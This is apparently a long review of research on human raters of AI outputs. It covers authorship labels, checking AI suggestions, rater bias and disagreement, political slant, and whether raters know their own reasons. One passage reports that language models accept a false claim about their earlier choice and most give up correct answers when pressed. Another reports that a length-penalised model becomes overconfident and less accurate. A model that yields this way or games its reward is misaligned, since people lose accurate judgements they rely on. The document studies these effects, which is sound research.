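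Labels often matter less for factual writing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how much the message changed people's views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they intended to share it. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* also found no significant differences between texts with an AI label and those with no stated source. Average trust was 5.21 with the label and 5.38 without it.

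Readers may care much more about who wrote a text when it is a personal message. University of Michigan's *most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes experiments in which more than 1,300 people read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. Those who knew that an AI had written the message judged the sender more harshly.

People's expectations can also change the effect of an AI label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Raters who compare a model's answers with human ones are in the same situation. The subject of the writing doesn't reliably predict whether a penalty will appear. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026)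 cites an older study in which readers preferred news articles with a human label to identical ones with a computer label, though the computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility when readers didn't know the source.

Using AI judges wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models chose which text better matched a literary style, first with true authorship labels and then with the labels swapped. The swap moved people's choices 13.7 points towards the text labelled as human, and the models' choices 34.3 points. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers of research papers gave lower ratings when the paper named an AI as its author, but not when it disclosed AI help with the writing.

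All these experiments estimate the effect of a label, not the effect of the actual author. If an AI wrote every text in a study, the results can't show whether readers would have liked human writing better. *Man vs. machine* separated the two effects by presenting research blogs by human and AI authors, each under both kinds of label. Comparing different blogs under the same label gives the effect of the text, and comparing the same blog under different labels gives the effect of the label.

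### Beck and colleagues on checking AI suggestions

Many raters accept or correct labels that an AI system suggests. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied what affects how well people catch the system's mistakes.

The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves and planted realistic errors, such as swapped digits or a figure for the wrong year. Experts had already settled the correct values, so every decision to accept or reject a suggestion could be scored as right or wrong.

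Each participant checked the same ten tables. The researchers varied the first three suggestions and measured performance on the other seven, four of which contained errors. They randomly varied three things, in all eight combinations. A week earlier, they had surveyed the participants' attitudes to AI.

| Factor | How it varied | Result on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Having to enter the correct value after rejecting a suggestion | At random | More errors accepted, fewer correct suggestions rejected |
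| First three suggestions all correct or all wrong | At random | No clear effect |
| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | At random | No consistent effect |
| Attitude to AI and automation | Measured, not assigned | Sceptics caught more errors, rejected more correct suggestions and were more accurate |

Requiring a correction made rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it, and people rejected fewer. Their overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The requirement seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging an error rather than making them worse at spotting one. That could still be a problem if a missed error matters more than a false alarm. The researchers suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. A developer could also ask for the value on every screen,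 so that accepting a suggestion takes as much effort as rejecting it.

The bonus was £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task. It may have been too small, or too few people may have expected to win it. Lack of knowledge was probably also a problem, and a bonus can't fix that. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions.

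Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, but this result is a correlation. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey, and they had chosen to come back for the second task. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but sceptics may also have been more careful or better at reading tables, which could explain their greater accuracy. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on later decisions, though it might have been expected to make people more suspicious.

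The sceptics' advantage might also disappear if the AI were rarely wrong, because they rejected more correct suggestions too. In this experiment, four of the last seven suggestions contained errors.

Some of the most accurate people in this study disliked AI, so a developer who screened out such raters as prejudiced would have lost them. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, however, readers with a low opinion of AI did respond to something irrelevant. They were less willing to recommend a story if it carried an AI label. A prior attitude is a reason to test someone's judgements, but it doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

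### When the changed feature carries information

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate extra length with a short answer about the benefits of exercise and a longer version, but the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone. A rater might have preferred the longer version for its advice, or the short one because they doubted the added claims.

The instructions for adding jargon specified language suited to technical readers, and those for removing it specified language a non-expert could understand. Raters who chose the plainer version may also have been judging clarity, which is a reasonable thing to value. Their choice is bias only if the rating standard excludes ease of understanding.

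Confidence may also be relevant if raters can't check the facts, as in the earlier example about when bridges opened. Giving raters the returns policy in the kettle case leaves them less reason to rely on confidence. Researchers can also ask a separate group whether the two versions make the same claims before anyone rates their quality.

### From a group to an individual rater

A gap between groups doesn't show which raters are biased or how many there are. In the kettle case, if the percentages are exact, at least 12% of raters would accept the confident version but reject the hedged one. The share could be as high as 42% if another 30% would do the reverse. So of the 140 people who accepted the confident version, between 17% and 60% would have rejected the hedged one.

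Having the same person judge both versions gives more information. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated their impression of a text's author, learned what percentage of the text an AI had supposedly written or edited, and then rated the author again. A drop in one person's rating is some evidence that the disclosure affected it, but people also change their answers when nothing has changed, and a participant who has just heard about AI may guess what the researcher expects. A control group that rates twice without the disclosure would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

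Stronger evidence that one rater is biased requires many pairs. If a rater chooses the confident version in 28 of 40 pairs, with the order shuffled and the content equal, the 95% interval for that rater's true rate is about 55% to 82%. That is reasonable evidence that the rater prefers confident versions, but a poor reason to reverse any particular one of the 28 choices.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

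Developers can use counterfactual pairs to correct a reward model as well as to test it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which a response with an unwanted feature was labelled as the worse of two. Across the five features, the average rate at which the models disagreed with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell clearly only for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for list formatting and agreeableness, although those increases could be due to chance.

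Such a correction may simply move the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The strength of the penalty is set by λ, and the researchers tried values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

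One plausible mechanism is that hedges add length. With λ at 4, a 15-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.6 points, so the model can gain reward by leaving it out. More generally, features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and a model that is no longer rewarded for one may rely more on another.

The usual tests can miss this because they use a fixed set of responses, while training leads the model to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on the fixed set can look the same whether a correction succeeds, shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select new responses, then measuring accuracy and several features, including ones the correction didn't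 target.

The experiment concerned reward models, so a similar shift in human raters would need its own test. If a developer told raters to stop rewarding length, a sensible check would be to give them new pairs of responses, some differing in length and others in confidence or flattery.

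## Disagreement between groups of raters

Counterfactual pairs can show that one group of raters responds to a feature and another doesn't, but not why. A developer needs to know why before deciding whose labels to use.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two raters may label the same output differently because one made a mistake, the instructions are unclear, or the raters know different facts or hold different values. A developer can find out which by changing one thing at a time and asking the raters again.

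Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her grandfather, who has mild dementia, refuses his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot suggests crushing them into his yoghurt and adds that he doesn't need to know. Ten raters apply a policy against advice that "could harm the user". Five mark the reply harmful and five acceptable.

| Source | What the developer does | What happens | Harmful / acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
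| Slip | Asks everyone to read the reply again | One rater notices the remark about not telling him and switches to "harmful" | 6 / 4 |
| Unclear instruction | Changes "the user" to "the user or anyone else" | Two raters who passed the reply because the user wasn't taking the tablets switch to "harmful" | 8 / 2 |
| Unequal knowledge | Shares a pharmacist's note that these tablets are safe to crush | Three raters who thought crushing would release the whole dose at once switch to "acceptable" | 5 / 5 |
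| Different values | Asks the raters to discuss the case | Nobody switches. Five think it wrong to deceive the man about his medicine, and five put his health first | 5 / 5 |

The raters are still split five to five, so their percent agreement hasn't changed. But six of them have switched labels, and all ten now accept the same facts and read the policy the same way.

These signs can mislead. Some raters would change their labels on a second reading regardless of what the developer changed. The developer attributes disagreement to values only by ruling out the other sources, so the real source may be a missing fact that nobody thought to share.

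Rewriting the instructions can also hide a difference of values. If the developer added a rule that deceiving a patient counts as harm, all ten raters would probably mark the reply harmful, even though five would disagree with the rule. The developer could keep that disagreement visible by asking separately whether the reply breaks the policy and whether the policy should forbid such replies.

### Ratings and raters' backgrounds

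Much of the early evidence on raters' backgrounds concerns toxic language. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social-media posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words.

Participants who denied racial inequality or resented minorities gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings for racism (r = −0.57). These beliefs could statistically account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Political conservatism was also correlated with lower ratings, but less strongly (r = −0.44).

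Race mattered less. Black participants rated the same posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for white participants, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one only about 58% of the time, so a rater's race is a poor guide to how that person will rate.

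More conservative participants, and those with stronger racist beliefs, were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A high threshold for calling anything toxic would have lowered their ratings of both kinds of post, so this pattern suggests that the raters were responding to different features of the posts.

The study has limits as evidence of bias. Sap and colleagues wanted participants' own opinions and gave them no policy to apply, so the ratings can't show who misapplied a standard. Some of the correlation is also almost guaranteed, because one of the posts played down anti-Black racism and people who agree with it are unlikely to call it racist. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, racist beliefs were still linked to ratings, but political leaning had no significant link with ratings of the prejudiced posts.

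Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, deliberately described differences between raters as diversity instead of bias. They recruited 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Everyone rated every conversation, so no group could seem harsher merely because it had seen worse ones. Among the ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with one another most on a measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

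Even in this project, the researchers discarded 19 raters, 15% of the total, for poor work such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They had to exclude these ratings as errors before they could treat the remaining variation as diversity among raters.

### Different thresholds or different judgements of severity

Two groups may score outputs differently because one has a lower threshold for calling something harmful. This difference is easier to correct than a disagreement about which outputs are worse. Suppose experts sort images as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and three groups score the same images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The table gives the share of images at each score that the experts called unsafe.

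| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Group B | never used | 5% | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| Group C | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% |

Group B scores every image one point higher than Group A, up to the maximum of 4. A 3 from B means the same as a 2 from A, so a developer can adjust for the difference. Group C recognises the extreme cases, but the images it scores 3 are no more likely to be unsafe than those it scores 1, so adjusting its scale can't put those images in order of risk.

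In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) devised two measures of how well scores track severity. They applied both to the scores that different ethnic, age and gender groups gave AI-generated images. The first measure rises if each higher score makes it more likely that the image is unsafe. The second rises if raters give unsafe images higher scores than safe ones.

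When Mishra and colleagues used trained experts' labels as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups scored lowest on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second, much like Group C. When they instead used the combined judgement of the other crowd raters, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. A developer who kept only the most "responsive" raters would therefore keep different people depending on the reference.

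The researchers suggest that the crowd's combined view misses harms that historically marginalised groups recognise, while the experts' guidelines may cover them. This is plausible, but the measures can't test it. The first measure is also higher for groups that use the whole scale, so a low value may partly reflect scoring habits.

In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, raters aged 18 to 24 matched the rest of the crowd's toxicity judgements most closely. The people who collected the data had suggested that young raters knew more of the slang, because the comments came from websites that young people use heavily. If unequal knowledge is the cause, giving older raters a glossary should narrow the gap.

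### Partisan readers and political slant

Political answers are a hard case because each side has a motive to see slant against itself. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of how 24 language models answered 30 political questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements comparing pairs of answers, without knowing which model had written them.

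On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They also saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies in the study, while Democrats saw one in models from seven.

Agreement between political opponents is better evidence that an answer departs from the right standard than agreement among allies, because opponents are unlikely to share a partisan bias. It still isn't proof, because, as Hall told Harrison, a factually correct answer may not always seem neutral.

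Expectations can also change these ratings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After talking to it, both Democrats and Republicans who had been told this were more likely to report such a bias, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Some of them may simply have repeated what the researchers told them. Hiding the model's name, as Westwood's team did, removes expectations about a particular model but not the belief that AI models in general lean left.

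In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped raters by their position on each issue rather than by party. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to questions on 20 issues, and many of the questions used the heated wording of real Reddit posts. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues. Approval scores ran from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree).

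| GPT's answer | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Liberal case only | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Conservative case only | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.69 | 0.68 |

People who disagreed about an issue often approved of the same answer to it. Raters with different values won't necessarily give different ratings, especially if their task is to judge how an answer treats both sides.

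Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion was 26% lower when the answer gave both sides than when it gave only theirs. In the same comparison, liberals' approval was 14% lower on whether to move police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to raters who objected to including the other side at all. One participant insisted that there was no second side to consider on school vouchers. These disagreements seem to reflect different values, although the researchers didn't test whether new facts or clearer instructions would reduce them.

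### What discussion can resolve

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied whether crowd workers could settle disagreements by talking. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and official guidelines determined the right answer for many of the sentences. The main condition had 316 workers and followed these steps:

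1. Each worker labelled the texts alone.
2. Software formed groups of three with one dissenter each, and the members discussed the text in two rounds of online chat under pseudonyms.
3. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Neither reconsidering alone nor seeing how others had voted produced a detectable improvement. Those two conditions had only 24 and 26 workers, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but discussion seems to have helped more than reconsidering alone.

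Workers also reported why they thought they had disagreed. Groups were less likely to reach agreement if members blamed personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Other things being equal, the odds of agreement were almost 90% lower if every member blamed taste than if nobody did. Disagreements in the sarcasm task weren't significantly harder to settle than those in the more objective task, so the reason for a disagreement was a better guide to whether a group would settle it than the type of task.

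A vague definition may have blocked agreement because the workers could not rewrite it. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a procedure that lets raters do this. It measures how much of the uncertainty about an item comes from ambiguity and how much from disagreement. Ambiguous items get more context. Raters discuss disputed items and write a guideline for similar cases, instead of only giving a verdict on the current one.

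Discussion produces the largest gains on tasks with right answers. In *Cicero* (2018), workers who argued over several turns raised their accuracy on a word-association task from 66.7% to 98.8%. On a task much like Schaekermann's sentence task, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier methods that allowed less interaction.

Discussion can also make people conform. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups with a two-to-one split were about as likely to settle on the majority's original label as not to (p = 0.44), and concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But some of the other groups never agreed on a label, so the result doesn't show how often a dissenter persuaded the other two. The researchers also offered workers a $0.50 bonus each time the whole group chose the correct answer, which rewarded agreement as well as accuracy. When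 groups that felt they lacked expertise did agree, their answer was more likely to be wrong.

A stronger test would use items with known answers and compare how often correct and incorrect dissenters win over the majority. If good reasons change people's minds, correct dissenters should succeed much more often. Asking everyone to label the items again in private a week later would show whether they had been persuaded or had only gone along with the group.

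### Whether to keep or resolve the variation

Some researchers want to keep differences between raters as information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Barbara Plank's argument that variation in human labels is often signal rather than noise, and Aida Davani and colleagues' finding that models that preserve individual raters' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues created jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a "jury" and a model predicts how those people would label an item. This keeps dissenting views instead of reducing them to a single majority label.

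The case against majority voting is strongest when few raters can see a fault. Suppose 15% of raters recognise a coded slur, and the developer draws five raters at random for each item. Raters who recognise it will be the majority on fewer than 3% of panels and absent from 44%. The majority may also come from a narrow section of the public. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention Santy and colleagues' finding that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

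The opposing position is that some variation between raters is error or prejudice, and that a policy needs one answer. The chatbot must either suggest hiding the tablets or not. If a policy forbids racist content, a rater who passes a racist post because he thinks racism is harmless has misapplied the policy. Counting his label as a valuable perspective would help let through content the policy forbids. Users who send the same request can also reasonably expect the same treatment, whichever raters judged similar cases.

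These arguments are partly about different stages of the work, since a developer can keep every label on record and still apply one published rule when the system has to act. Stray and colleagues propose such a rule for political answers. It first excludes any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the remaining answers, it picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The answer that gave each side one paragraph met this test on 60% of the issues.

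This rule gives a single answer without anyone having to decide who is right about abortion. But the researchers tested it only on questions of value. On a question of fact, one side may be wrong, and Hall told Harrison that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions of slant. Someone must still decide which disagreements are about values, and the two camps are most likely to clash over that decision.

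### Evidence that could decide a case

A developer can often find the source of a disagreement by assigning raters to different conditions at random. Suppose 300 new raters disagree about the yoghurt reply. They all rate it again, 100 with nothing changed, 100 with a clearer policy and 100 with the pharmacist's note. If 8% of the first group switch labels, 11% of the second and 40% of the third, missing knowledge explains far more of the disagreement than slips or unclear wording do.

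The developer can use the relevance test to detect prejudice. A rater who excuses insults to Black people may do so because he believes in free speech generally, in which case he should be equally lenient about the same insults to white people. If he objects only to the insults to white people, he is treating like cases differently. The developer can also ask a rater who rates a harmless post in African American English as toxic to judge the same message in standard English. If she rates that version as less toxic, she was responding to the dialect.

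When a minority of raters sees a harm that others miss, the developer can look for outside evidence, as with the coded slur. Complaints or injuries, for example, can show whether a type of advice is dangerous. If the majority changes its labels after seeing this evidence, the minority had better information. If raters accept the evidence but still disagree about how much harm is tolerable, they differ in values.

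More ratings won't settle this kind of disagreement. The developer has to choose a rule on other grounds, including who would be harmed if the choice were wrong. In the yoghurt case that is the grandfather, and none of the ten raters can speak for him.

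## What raters can report about their reasons and biases

When raters disagree, or one gives a surprising score, the simplest thing a developer can do is ask for their reasons. The answers are a useful check only if raters know what influenced their scores. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people have this kind of self-knowledge, and some researchers have recently tested it in people who rate AI outputs.

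### The stockings study and its critics

In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them gave position as a reason. They mentioned differences they thought they had noticed, and nearly all said no when the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered.

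In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this study and many others to argue that people have little or no direct introspective access to the processes behind their judgements. In their view, someone who has to give a reason looks for a plausible one, drawing on common theories about causes. People think that good fabric makes stockings attractive and that position doesn't, so they mention the fabric. Similarly, a rater who picks the longer of two answers might say it was more accurate, because good answers are supposed to be accurate.

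Nisbett and Wilson still expected people to report an influence correctly when it was easy to notice and seemed a likely cause. In such cases, though, a stranger could have guessed the influence too. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders' guesses about what had influenced participants closely resembled the participants' own reports.

People may not notice that their judgement has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the position they had defended. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. A rater whose standard has drifted over a month of work might also sincerely deny the change.

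Critics challenged Nisbett and Wilson's evidence and their conclusion. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) describes their review of earlier research as selective and argues that the data don't hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what a researcher wants. The resemblance between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses is also ambiguous. If a woman says she drank water because she was thirsty, a bystander would probably guess the same, but she may still know it in a way the bystander doesn't. Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found evidence that participants had some access to them.

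*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be right that the last pair seemed softest to her without knowing that its position made it seem so. Likewise, a rater may report correctly that an answer seemed well informed but not know why.

### Swapped faces and swapped responses

The stockings study showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't be right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected,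 then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had chosen, for example praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn.

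The researchers named this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but none had developed into a research programme.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to preference labels. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with one response labelled as their selection and had to justify choosing it. For four choices per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

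| What the justification described | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response the participant had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that discussed the planet Venus. The other wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. When the rejected explanation appeared as the participant's choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate and repeated its claim about brightness.

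Such cases show that a fluent justification can be unrelated to the choice it is supposed to explain. But they made up only about a fifth of the swaps, and more of the justifications matched the participant's real choice, even though the other response was on the screen. Language models did most of the sorting and a person checked it, but a vague comment can be hard to assign to one response or the other.

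The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps escaped notice. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly objected in the justification. Nine people never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out late, or taken it for a technical fault and carried on to finish and get paid. The figure could also be quite different in another group of 50, because all 18 objections came from just 11 people.

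### What an unnoticed swap leaves open

A rater who doesn't notice a swap may still have had a good reason for her first choice. She could compare the two responses while both were on the screen, but to notice the swap she has to remember which one she chose after they have gone, and she could forget the wording within a few seconds. The 69 justifications that described the original choice suggest that many participants did have a reason and remembered it.

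Many of the preferences may also have been weak. The pairs came from the dataset labelled by Anthropic's crowd workers, and Wu's participants agreed with those labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. If two responses seem almost equally good, either is easy to defend. For the human experiment, Wu doesn't report how strongly participants preferred the response they chose, so we can't tell whether they would overlook a swap when the difference was large.

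The swaps also didn't change any ordinary preference label, because participants had already made their choices. Wu argues that a rater who doesn't object lets a corrupted label through. That would be true if a platform mixed up its records and relied on raters to catch the mistake, but errors don't normally get into preference data that way. Many annotation tools also keep both responses on the screen and never ask for a written justification.

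Test–retest reliability would be better evidence about the choices themselves. If participants usually picked the same response again, even in pairs where they had missed the swap, their preferences were real but poorly remembered. If they repeated their choices no more often than chance, the original choices carried little information. The researcher would need to leave the test pairs unswapped for some participants, because a swap may change later choices. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, people's later choices shifted towards the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen.

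Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on the same dataset with between 0 and 50% of the labels reversed at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% were reversed. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. A developer who tracked only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of signal.

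He then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and used the model trained on unaltered labels to score the picks. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. This experiment shows what happens if labels are wrong at a given rate, but not whether choice blindness makes them wrong, or how often.

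Using AI judges instead of people wouldn't solve the problem of unreliable explanations. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between two responses, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could still see their original answers in the conversation. When the first answer contained a choice but no reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models also gave up their choice when Wu urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4% among the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test.

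### Comparing reported weights with choices

Swaps test whether people remember a choice. Researchers use policy capturing to test whether people know what generally drives their choices. They collect many judgements from a person about items that vary in known ways, estimate how much weight the person gave to each attribute, and compare these fitted weights with the weights the person reports.

Suppose a rater called Mei scores eight answers from 1 to 10. The answers cover every combination of accurate or inaccurate, clear or unclear, and long or short.

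| | Unclear, short | Unclear, long | Clear, short | Clear, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Accurate | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Her accurate answers average 7 and her inaccurate ones 3, so accuracy is worth 4 points. Clear answers average 5.5 and unclear ones 4.5, so clarity is worth 1 point. Long answers average 6.5 and short ones 3.5, so length is worth 3. To turn these into shares, divide each by the total:

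fitted weight of an attribute = its effect on the score / sum of all the effects

Mei then says how much each attribute mattered to her.

| | Effect in points | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 50% | 60% |
| Clarity | 1 | 12.5% | 30% |
| Length | 3 | 37.5% | 10% |

The correlation between Mei's reported and fitted weights is 0.43, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly in line and 0 would mean they had no such relationship. Mei is right that accuracy mattered most to her, but she greatly underestimates how much length affected her ratings. If the standard doesn't count length, its effect is a bias she probably wouldn't have mentioned.

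The method depends on the attributes varying independently, as length and accuracy do in Mei's eight answers. Otherwise a rater who rewards accuracy may appear to reward length. Fitted weights also depend on how much the attributes vary. If the long answers were only ten words longer than the short ones, length would probably have a smaller effect on Mei's ratings, so its fitted weight would fall even though her attitude to length hadn't changed.

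### Evidence that people know their own weights

The strongest evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's scepticism comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

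Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants chose by weighing all the attributes and adding the results, which earlier researchers had usually assumed everyone does. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, so the team fitted whichever method best explained each person's choices.

The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when people who did so were excluded. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44. Three of them predicted one as high as 0.80.

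The other two studies tested whether participants were only guessing their weights from their own behaviour, as an outsider might. New participants each saw all the choices one original participant had made and estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the original participants' own estimates.

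This result is hard to explain if people have only common theories and their own behaviour to go on. The original participants could also have drawn on private memories or beliefs about themselves, so it doesn't prove introspection. But if such beliefs explained the advantage, one might expect greater accuracy from people with more experience of choosing homes or films, and from outsiders judging people of similar age, race and background to their own, and neither group was more accurate.

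People reported their methods less accurately than their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how insightful people considered themselves. A developer therefore can't identify raters with good self-knowledge by asking them how insightful they are.

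Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about people choosing schools. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the stated weights had an average correlation of only 0.34 to 0.54 with weights fitted to people's choices, and the stated weights predicted a different choice in 16 to 21% of decisions.

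Measurement error explains some of this gap. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who knew their weights perfectly and chose accordingly, the correlation in the first study was 0.79, not 1. The human participants' correlation was 0.52, so they seem to have known their weights imperfectly even after allowing for measurement error.

The two research teams also calculated different correlations, because Morris and colleagues compared the nine attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time. Suppose every parent puts between 40% and 50% of the weight on graduation rate and about 5% on test scores. They may all know that graduation rate matters more, which would give a high correlation within each person. But the parent at 50% may not report a higher figure than the parent at 40%, so the correlation across parents could be low. Raters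 may likewise know that accuracy matters more to them than style without knowing whether they care about style more than their colleagues do.

### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

AI responses are quite different from homes and schools, because they don't come with a table of their attributes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied stated priorities in the PRISM dataset, whose participants came from many countries. Participants first rated how important it was for an AI model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held several conversations and scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

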